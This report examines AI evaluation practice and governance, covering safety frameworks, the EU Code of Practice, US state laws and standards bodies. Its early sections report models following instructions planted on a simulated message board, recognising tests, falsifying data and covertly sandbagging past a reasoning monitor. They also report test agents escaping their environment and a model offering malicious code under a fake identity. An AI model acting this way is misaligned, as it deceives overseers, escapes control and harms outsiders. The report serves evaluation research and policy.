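OpenAI has since built tests for this behaviour. In one, an agent with an ordinary browsing task comes across a simulated message board containing instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged with it in 27 percent and never followed the instructions. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test after seeing the failure. OpenAI also acknowledges that none of its new measurements cover communication between agents working for the same user in the same session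 of its coding tool, which it had noticed internally.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. It may also deliberately score low, which researchers call sandbagging. This was probably a minor problem with GPT-4, since METR's agents poorly understood their own situation, but it is a serious problem now.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high setting for reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Because Astra so often recognised tests and Apollo had little time, Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about how well aligned the model was.

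A model that recognises a test does not always perform differently. In one test, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think high scores might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52 percent of samples, yet it still answered correctly.

Evaluators may not notice when a model cheats in this way. In an experiment described in the Astra card, OpenAI told the model to score low on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was trying to. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. A commentary on the card, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, disputes OpenAI's view that some of Astra's better behaviour is good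 news and not a warning sign.

Unlike the other two, this blind spot arose because models improved. ARC could reasonably assume that GPT-4 was not failing tasks deliberately. An evaluator who reuses ARC's method on a 2026 model needs evidence for that assumption.

### Tests that harm outsiders

The 2023 evaluators took precautions. Kinniment and colleagues often had a person review an agent's actions before they took effect, and in the phishing task they redirected any emails to themselves. But ARC's earlier test had involved a real TaskRabbit worker, who asked a direct question and got a false answer. Human review is practical for 48 runs with clumsy agents but much harder when hundreds of capable agents work at once.

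In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment by chaining several software flaws. Anthropic, Google and Meta also confirmed in 2026 that models under test had entered outside systems. According to the Astra card, some of the models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model's belief that it is in a test can therefore make the test more dangerous as well as less informative.

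OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and monitoring that can alert staff to stop a run. In very difficult hacking tasks, it also placed a second, forbidden target near the one the model was supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra did so in none.

AISI's results were less reassuring. It gave Astra hard hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra targeted outsiders, for instance by offering malicious code to an open-source project under a fake identity. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

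No real project was at risk because other language models simulated everything Astra did. But Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes spotted mistakes in it, so AISI could not tell whether Astra would behave the same way in reality. Evaluators now have to choose between sealed-off tests, which protect outsiders but are easier to recognise, and realistic ones that could do damage.

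### Whether a safe release validates the tests

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* warns against treating an uneventful release as proof that the tests work. Its title comes from research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Those flights returned safely, so the damage came to seem acceptable without anyone having to be reckless. Engineers who wanted to delay *Challenger*'s last launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

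The paper draws its evidence from *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its authors chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Organisations that took similar risks and corrected themselves would not appear in this sample.

The evaluators have also been more careful in their reports than the argument suggests. In 2023, METR refused to vouch for the next generation of models. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable. Evaluation methods have also changed quickly. OpenAI published results from several tests based on the Hugging Face incident within about two months of it, whereas the FDA issued guidance on software like ImageChecker 14 years after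 approving ImageChecker.

The argument has better support in what happened after evaluators reported limits. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that ARC needed to do more before anyone could judge reliably, then released GPT-4. In 2024 METR and Apollo assessed GPT-4o only after its text version was on sale. In 2026 Apollo had three days with Astra, and AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors detect misbehaviour when Astra acts as an agent. The tests improved over these years, but developers kept releasing models before outside evaluators had finished, and a caveat published the same day as the model does little to protect the public.

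METR's later tests confirmed ARC's conclusion, which is a fair defence of GPT-4's release but weak support for releasing a much more capable model on similarly incomplete evidence.

### From early access to embedded evaluators

In late 2026 two developers began giving outside evaluators a different kind of access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

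| Evaluator | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, GPT-4, 2023 | Several early versions | No fine-tuning and no final version |
| METR and Apollo, GPT-4o, 2024 | Tests of autonomy and scheming | Began after the text version's release |
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Near-final version, with its reasoning visible for two days | Three days in total |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
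| Four organisations at OpenAI, November 2026 | Work inside the company within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication |

ARC could test only the versions OpenAI gave it, and its main results first appeared in OpenAI's own report. Embedded evaluators can publish their own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. These evaluators may also be able to watch a model during development, as METR recommended in 2023. Such access matters more now that serious incidents have occurred during testing, before public release.

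Working inside a company may also make evaluators less independent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* describes how Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled their own engineers' objections. The risk is smaller for METR's staff because they do not work for Anthropic, but Anthropic still decides whether they can stay.

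## How company safety frameworks were written into European and US state rules

Testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer helps only if the developer has decided what to do if it can. In September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release, Anthropic published a policy that tied the results of such tests to specific safeguards. Other companies wrote similar policies, and legislators in Europe and three US states then based rules on them.

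These documents are called frontier safety frameworks. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first. Anthropic modelled it loosely on the US biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous microbes. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. Name a capability that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon.
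2. Define a threshold for that capability and test new models against it.
3. Decide in advance which safeguards a model needs once it reaches the threshold. Some prevent misuse, and others prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.
4. Pause if a model gets there before the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the last step as perhaps the most notable. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company also wanted its policy to be an example that others might draw on.

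Governments helped spread these frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a framework, state the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. They had until a summit in France in early 2025 to publish the details. The companies had agreed on what a framework should contain, but each still chose its own thresholds.

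### What twelve companies had in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the first three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 2025 edition checked whether nine newer frameworks had the same components, and METR updated the comparison that December.

| Component | Policies with it, March 2025 | Policies with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
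| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards against misuse after release | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

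These figures show that the form spread widely. But METR searched the newer policies for components it had found in the first three, so the table would omit anything new they added. A written commitment also doesn't prove that a company carries it out.

The lists of risks overlap too. Of the 12 policies in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 11 cover biological or chemical weapons, 11 cover cyberattacks or malicious software, and six cover AI that automates AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list manipulation, and only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination.

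Policies with the same heading can have different thresholds. OpenAI measures how much more a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. The version of Anthropic's policy in METR's March edition used online resources from 2023 as its baseline. A model is more likely to reach OpenAI's threshold, because novices had less help in 2021 than in 2023. Two companies could therefore get identical test results and reach different conclusions about whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

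### Nine versions in under three years

In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its latest tests under its own policy had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The policy required a safety buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous, but the tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

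A February 2026 rewrite went much further. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also recommended stronger protection against theft by governments for the whole industry, but would no longer adopt it alone. The company argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that pausing alone could let a less careful rival take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

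In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses overall risk and gives the company's reasons for going ahead. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as an improvement on commitments the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without adding comparable reports.

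Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is the policy's ninth version. Other developers have also revised their policies, sometimes in different directions. Between METR's two 2025 editions, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. A Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains one way to meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security,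 and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each company to adopt a framework with measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier its model has not yet reached. The company must describe the safeguards for each tier and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. These requirements are close to Anthropic's original four steps. The Code also names four risks that every signatory must assess.

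| Risk named in the Code | Coverage in METR's December 2025 list |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents | 11 of 12 policies cover biological or chemical weapons, but not all include radiological and nuclear ones |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12, counting Cohere's entry on malicious software |
| Loss of human control | 8 of 12 cover some form of it, such as misalignment, self-replication or automated AI research |
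| Harmful manipulation | 2 of 12 |

The last row is the best evidence that the Code did more than copy company frameworks. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list of risks, but as a signatory it has to assess manipulation. Signatories must also look for further risks, such as threats to public mental health and the concentration of power.

The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods, open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and elicitation that at least matches what a likely attacker could manage. It does not name particular tests or set a pass mark. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations, but Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so not every outside evaluator was getting that long.

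The FDA's rule for retinal software also sets no pass marks, but FDA reviewers judge the results before a product goes on sale. Under the Code, the company judges its own results and sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it releases the model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has since given companies a ready-made version, based mainly on the Code and partly on METR's comparison of company policies. For biological weapons, it names three models whose developers had taken extra precautions: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It suggests presuming that any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks has also reached the threshold. Similarly, AEYE's pass marks matched the results of IDx-DR. METR's presumption is easier to overturn because the draft allows for better evidence, such as a laboratory study.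 METR also does not present the draft as an ideal framework.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Developers often release several related models, and testing each as if it were the first would be wasteful. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it should not have to repeat everything for Sonnet.

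The Code allows this through a comparison with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

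The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it passes three tests of its own:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause that kind of harm.
- Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase that adds no material risk.
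- No known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, is likely to increase the risk materially.

If the company is unsure about the measurements or the reference model, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model called Alpha and wants to release a cheaper successor, Beta. These scores are invented.

| Benchmark | Alpha | Beta |
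|---|---|---|
| General ability | 72 | 70 |
| Biological weapons | 60 | 57 |
| Cyberattacks | 41 | 48 |
| Manipulation | 35 | 35 |

Beta can qualify on the risks of biological weapons and manipulation if the other conditions hold. On cyberattacks, it qualifies only if the developer can show that seven extra points make no material difference. If Beta, unlike Alpha, can work alone for days and send messages to other agents, that creates new ways to lose control of it. Beta then fails the first test for loss of control, whatever its scores.

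The developer would then need independent evaluators for cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for the other two risks. After release, it would not have to give outside evaluators free access to study those other two risks. If Beta qualified for every risk, the developer could skip the updated report that the Code otherwise requires every six months for a company's most capable models. It would not have to publish a summary of its report either, but it would still have to explain to the AI Office why Beta qualified. If Alpha later lost its status as a safe reference, the developer would have six months to find another reference model or do the work it had skipped.

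The reasoning resembles that of a 510(k) clearance, but careless testing has a different effect. A medical device has to perform about as well as its predicate, so a careless trial that makes it look worse hurts the company's application. Under the Code, a low score on a dangerous capability helps the developer, so a careless test that understates the capability helps too. A model may also score low because it refuses to answer, as GPT-6 Astra did on laboratory questions. To prevent misleadingly low scores, the Code requires companies to minimise both weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance, so the clause is only as reliable as the methods they use to do this.

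The rule against higher scores also limits how far standards can slip. A new flagship model will usually score higher than the last one, so its developer cannot use the clause to avoid outside tests. The Code does not explicitly specify whether a model that qualified by comparison can serve as the next reference, so it is unclear whether companies can build long chains of comparisons as they do with medical devices. But a reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside evaluation arguably has not. If the AI Office reads the Code this way, a model that qualified by comparison cannot serve as the reference for another.

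Models released before the Code can serve as references, which is a weakness because nobody assessed them under it. The company also decides whether a new model qualifies. In April 2026 the FDA refused to let one clearance replace a review of a company's next radiology product. The Code lets companies make a similar judgement, though only about models that appear no more dangerous than an earlier one. If the developer overlooked a danger when it assessed Alpha, it may well overlook it again when it compares Beta with Alpha.

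### Three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, and the legislature based a much narrower bill, SB 53, on their report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments before deploying a powerful new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic wrote that these duties would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed.

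The law requires developers' frameworks to cover certain subjects, such as how they define thresholds and assess whether a model has reached them. Developers choose where to set the thresholds and which tests to run.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The reporting deadline is stricter than California's, but both laws rely on frameworks that the companies write.

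Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. How much the audits achieve will depend on whether auditors judge the quality of a company's tests or only confirm that it ran the tests it had promised.

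A law that penalises companies for breaking their own promises may encourage them to promise less. Anthropic now has two documents, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate framework for complying with SB 53. According to Anthropic, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. The 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, so the compliance framework has the broader list of risks. Anthropic keeps its more ambitious goals in the voluntary policy, where it can change them freely.

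### Choosing models by the size of their training run

Regulators chose which models to cover based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, the figure President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used for reporting requirements.

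A common estimate for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds it. A model with a trillion parameters would reach California's threshold with about 17 trillion tokens.

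Compute was a practical choice for a first rule because developers can calculate it before they finish training, and larger training runs had generally produced more capable models. Regulators also needed a way to choose which models to test before anyone had tested them. But models are not known to become dangerous at either figure.

The European threshold soon looked too low. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face the extra duties. The threshold may have been suitable when the Act passed and few models exceeded it, but estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. Duties meant for a few leading developers could therefore apply to many companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

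A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations. The threshold doesn't count the computing power used to run a model, which made a large difference in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test.

The European threshold is easier to correct than California's. The Commission can change it without a new AI Act, and a company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The drafters also suggested adding thresholds based on capabilities. California's threshold is in the statute, so the legislature has to amend it, although under the law a state department gives yearly advice on updating the definitions.

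### Untested habits or a flexible form?

There is good evidence that legislators codified the practices of a few firms. Williams and Freund write that the company frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The oldest framework was less than two years old when the EU's Code of Practice appeared, and Anthropic had already admitted to gaps in its early tests. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, yet the Code requires companies to decide whether their risks are acceptable.

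The strongest counterevidence is how much companies can still change. The reactor rule of 1974 prescribed a calculation down to the formula for escaping water, and parts of it are still in use. By contrast, the Code requires signatories to review their frameworks at least every 12 months and keep their methods up to date, so a better test for biological weapons can replace a worse one without changing the law. The drafters also recommended reviewing the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

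The second reading is more convincing for the tests, and the first for the structure around them. Keeping some of that structure fixed may be beneficial. Seven months after the Code appeared, Anthropic abandoned its implied promise to pause, but as a signatory it is still not allowed to proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. This gives the old commitment some legal weight, although Anthropic writes the criteria for that judgement.

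Like the frameworks, the Code has each company assess its own models. This inherited feature is harder to defend, since Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. The Code does require companies to tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the wider risk, such as a much more efficient way to train models. But it sets no limit on the combined risk from several developers, each of which may have judged its own share acceptable.

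## Standards bodies: when to fix a test method for AI

The EU's Code of Practice requires "state-of-the-art" methods but leaves companies to decide which tests qualify. In older industries, technical standards usually specify the test. A bicycle helmet standard, for example, specifies how to drop the helmet and how severe a shock may reach the head inside. AI has few such standards, and experts disagree about whether it is too early to write them.

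### How a voluntary text gains force

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) uses the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition of a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process". Experts write the standard, and a recognised organisation usually approves and publishes it. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), manufacturers, buyers, users and regulators can all take part, under strict rules for voting and handling objections. The Internet Engineering Task Force requires only "rough consensus". Since about the 1980s, small groups of companies have also written their own standards, which is quicker because they consult fewer people.

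Most standards are voluntary, but they can become hard to avoid. If a hospital writes a standard into a purchase contract, a supplier that ignores it breaks the contract. A court deciding whether a manufacturer was careless may compare its product with the relevant standard, and legislators sometimes cite standards in laws.

EU law adds a stronger incentive to follow a standard. The European Commission can ask Europe's standards bodies to write a standard that matches a law's requirements. Once the EU lists this harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the law. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method meets the law's requirements. The technical committee that writes the standard can therefore settle much of what the law means in practice.

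### Standards for managing and standards for testing

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers management systems and contains no test. ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical technology, published it in 2023. It requires a company to assess the risks of its AI, make someone responsible for them, audit its own work and correct problems.

Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants, and both follow ISO/IEC 42001. One checks for discrimination by comparing the software's rankings of 10,000 real applications from men and women. The other uses 50 invented CVs. Both might be certified, because the standard covers how they organise these checks and leaves the choice of test largely to them. A standard for the test method would specify which applications to use and how to calculate the difference between the groups.

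Management standards are easier to agree on than test methods, because a committee can decide who should be responsible for a risk before anyone knows the best way to measure it. They also go out of date more slowly. But they do not make two companies' results comparable, and a company can manage a test carefully without noticing that the test misses something.

### The cost of waiting in Europe

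The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software and AI in medical devices. These systems must be accurate, robust and secure, but engineers also need to know how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work this out, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, took on the work. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) describes what followed.

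| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| Mid-2026 | The EU amends the Act and postpones the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
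| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The first deadline was probably never realistic. It allowed 23 months, but a European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At that pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in 2029, after the last of the new dates. The only standard finished so far covers management, which fits the idea that management standards are easier to write.

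The EU gave the lack of standards as one reason for postponing the rules, so job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections. Companies that want to comply early still don't know what evidence will be enough, the same uncertainty that seems to have slowed the makers of new medical devices in Stern's study. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

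For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. It points companies to the Code of Practice, but following the Code does not give them the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would. If the Commission made a request now and the work took the average six years, the standard would be ready in late 2032. GPT-4 came out less than four years ago, and its evaluators had no test for hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board. A committee working at the usual speed would have to foresee changes at least that large, or write a standard general enough to still apply after them.

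### What the guidance for frontier models recommends

In the meantime, evaluators of frontier models rely on voluntary guidance. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a short list of recommendations. A much longer report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, followed in 2025.

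Governments came later. In early 2026 NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, about tests that a computer can run and score. NIST wrote in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, issued *Best Practice*. It builds on the NIST draft and is meant for independent evaluators.

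| Guidance | Elicitation | Agents | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2024 | Try several wordings of each question | Not discussed, though evaluators should test the finished system as well as the model | Publish some of the test questions and keep the rest secret |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | Match the effort of a realistic attacker, and use a version of the model that rarely refuses | Allow for tools and supporting programs | Explain the thresholds and consider giving margins of error |
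| NIST draft, 2026 | Optimise the model's performance before measuring it | Includes advice on testing them | Make results transparent and reproducible |
| International network, 2026 | Adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another | Outside its scope | Keep full records, give margins of error and number each version of the test |

The Forum's 2025 report also explains how a developer can decide how much testing a model needs.

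1. Compare the new model's scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. This takes days and is often enough for a less capable model.
2. If the comparison is not reassuring, test whether the model can help with a step that stops most attackers, such as practical laboratory work. This can take a couple of weeks.
3. If the model removes the known obstacles, simulate a large part of the attack. For example, researchers can compare novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary online resources.

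The comparison in step 1 closely resembles the clause on "similarly safe or safer" models in the Code of Practice, which the EU published three months after the Forum's report. Experts were already drafting the Code when the report came out, so either could have influenced the other.

An evaluator who tries 50 prompts and reports the best score will overstate the model's ability, because some prompts do well by luck. The network's advice on elicitation is therefore to split the questions into three groups. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, adjust their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 percent, and calculate the final score from the remaining 20 to 30 percent.

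Using most of the questions for adjustments makes the final score much less certain when a test has few questions. If a benchmark has 100 questions and evaluators keep 25 for the final score, a model that gets about half of them right has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 10 if all 100 counted. The network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that evaluators with many questions can use a smaller share for adjustments. But tests of dangerous abilities are often small, because experts have to write them. METR's 12 tasks in 2023 would have left about three for the final score.

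The network also offers a sensible way to improve elicitation while keeping results comparable. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they may prompt each model differently if they want to know the best it can do. They can then give a newer model better tools without making the scores meaningless.

### Where the advice came from, and what it leaves out

Much of this guidance records what evaluators had already learned from experience. In 2024, OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse questions, and in 2025 the Forum recommended testing such versions. The Forum's sources include METR's elicitation guidelines and work by the UK's AI Security Institute and NIST. The international network took its three-way split from the UK institute and refers readers to NIST on how models cheat in tests.

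This is mostly a good way to pass on a template, since later evaluators get the corrections as well as the original method. But a few organisations supplied much of the advice, so documents that make the same recommendation may be repeating one group's experience. That makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

The network's document does not cover agents, safeguards, how models tend to behave, or how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It acknowledges these gaps and suggests other sources for several of them. The network's members started with automated tests partly because they expect new evaluators to run those first.

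But the need for agreement probably affected the choice too. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that when members met in San Diego in 2025, they agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but not on how. If a group publishes only what its members agree on, it will tend to cover older, settled methods and leave out the newest risks. The document appeared in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

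NIST is filling some of the gaps. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's abilities, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's current term for AI.) In August, NIST (2026) published TEVV-Athlon, a framework that organisations can adapt to many kinds of AI, including agents. This flexibility helps the framework stay useful, but organisations that adapt it differently may not be able to compare their results.

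### A standard with no committee

RealToxicityPrompts became a standard without anyone voting on it. The test gives a language model the beginnings of sentences, and Perspective API, a Google service, scores the continuations. Branford and Kraft call the test the "presumed and accepted standard" for classifying toxic language.

A formal committee might have chosen the same test, but it would probably have asked whose idea of toxic language the service reflected and whether a standard should depend on one company's product. It could also have appointed someone to replace the scoring method if Google withdrew the service. Google is due to shut it down, and no one is responsible for replacing it.

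If researchers switch to another scoring tool, new results will not be comparable with old ones unless the new tool also rescores the earlier models' answers. Saving those answers makes rescoring much cheaper and keeps it possible even if a developer has withdrawn the old model, which is a strong reason to follow the network's advice to keep full records. Saved answers do not help when the questions themselves need to change, because the earlier models never answered the new questions.

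Benchmark developers often have little reason to maintain their benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*, and only one regularly updated a published benchmark. The others had not updated theirs and had no plans to. They lacked time, money or new data, and some did not know whether anyone used their work. One had presented a benchmark at a conference and put it online, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it.

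The interviewees with industry experience evaluated their own products with red teaming, records of real conversations and user complaints, rather than relying on published benchmarks. They changed these internal tests constantly. Public benchmarks can therefore become outdated while better methods stay inside companies, where outsiders cannot check them. A sample of five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common this is. But the study suggests why a public test may stay in use even when its creator knows it is flawed.

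### The dispute over timing

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) made the best case for early standards. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) It argued that governments were about to base decisions on tests whose quality nobody controlled. The wording of a question could change a model's score substantially, and results on one science benchmark varied noticeably across ten runs. Meta had tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but not what happened after someone cheaply removed the safeguards. Since anyone could download the model, the test was a poor measure of the real danger.

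They proposed an EU taskforce of independent experts to set standards for four qualities:

- Internal validity: the result is correct for the conditions of the test.
- External validity: it also predicts what happens outside the test.
- Reproducibility: someone who repeats the test gets a consistent result.
- Portability: other organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment.

The Code of Practice later required the first three, though its drafters may not have taken them from this proposal. These requirements apply to evidence in general, so a standards body can fix them early without fixing any particular test. An evaluator could satisfy them with a 2023 question set or a 2026 agent test.

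Paskov and colleagues recognised the dangers of their plan. Rigid standards could stop evaluators from trying better methods, and extra paperwork could keep new evaluators out of a field that needed them. A standard could also give people a false sense of security.

Abdu and Jacobs instead object that companies and governments already talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, although no broad group has agreed on them. In other industries, people first agree on a standard and then evaluate whether products meet it. In AI, a company can publish a test it designed itself, score well on it and present the result as proof of safety. This gives the company authority over questions on which its engineers have no special expertise, such as what counts as a harmful stereotype.

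One of their examples is Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that AI testing was in its infancy compared with testing for aeroplanes and cars and called for funding to improve it. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation while industry experts develop the measurements. The testimony may have had that effect, but Amodei was right about the state of testing, even if saying so suited Anthropic's interests.

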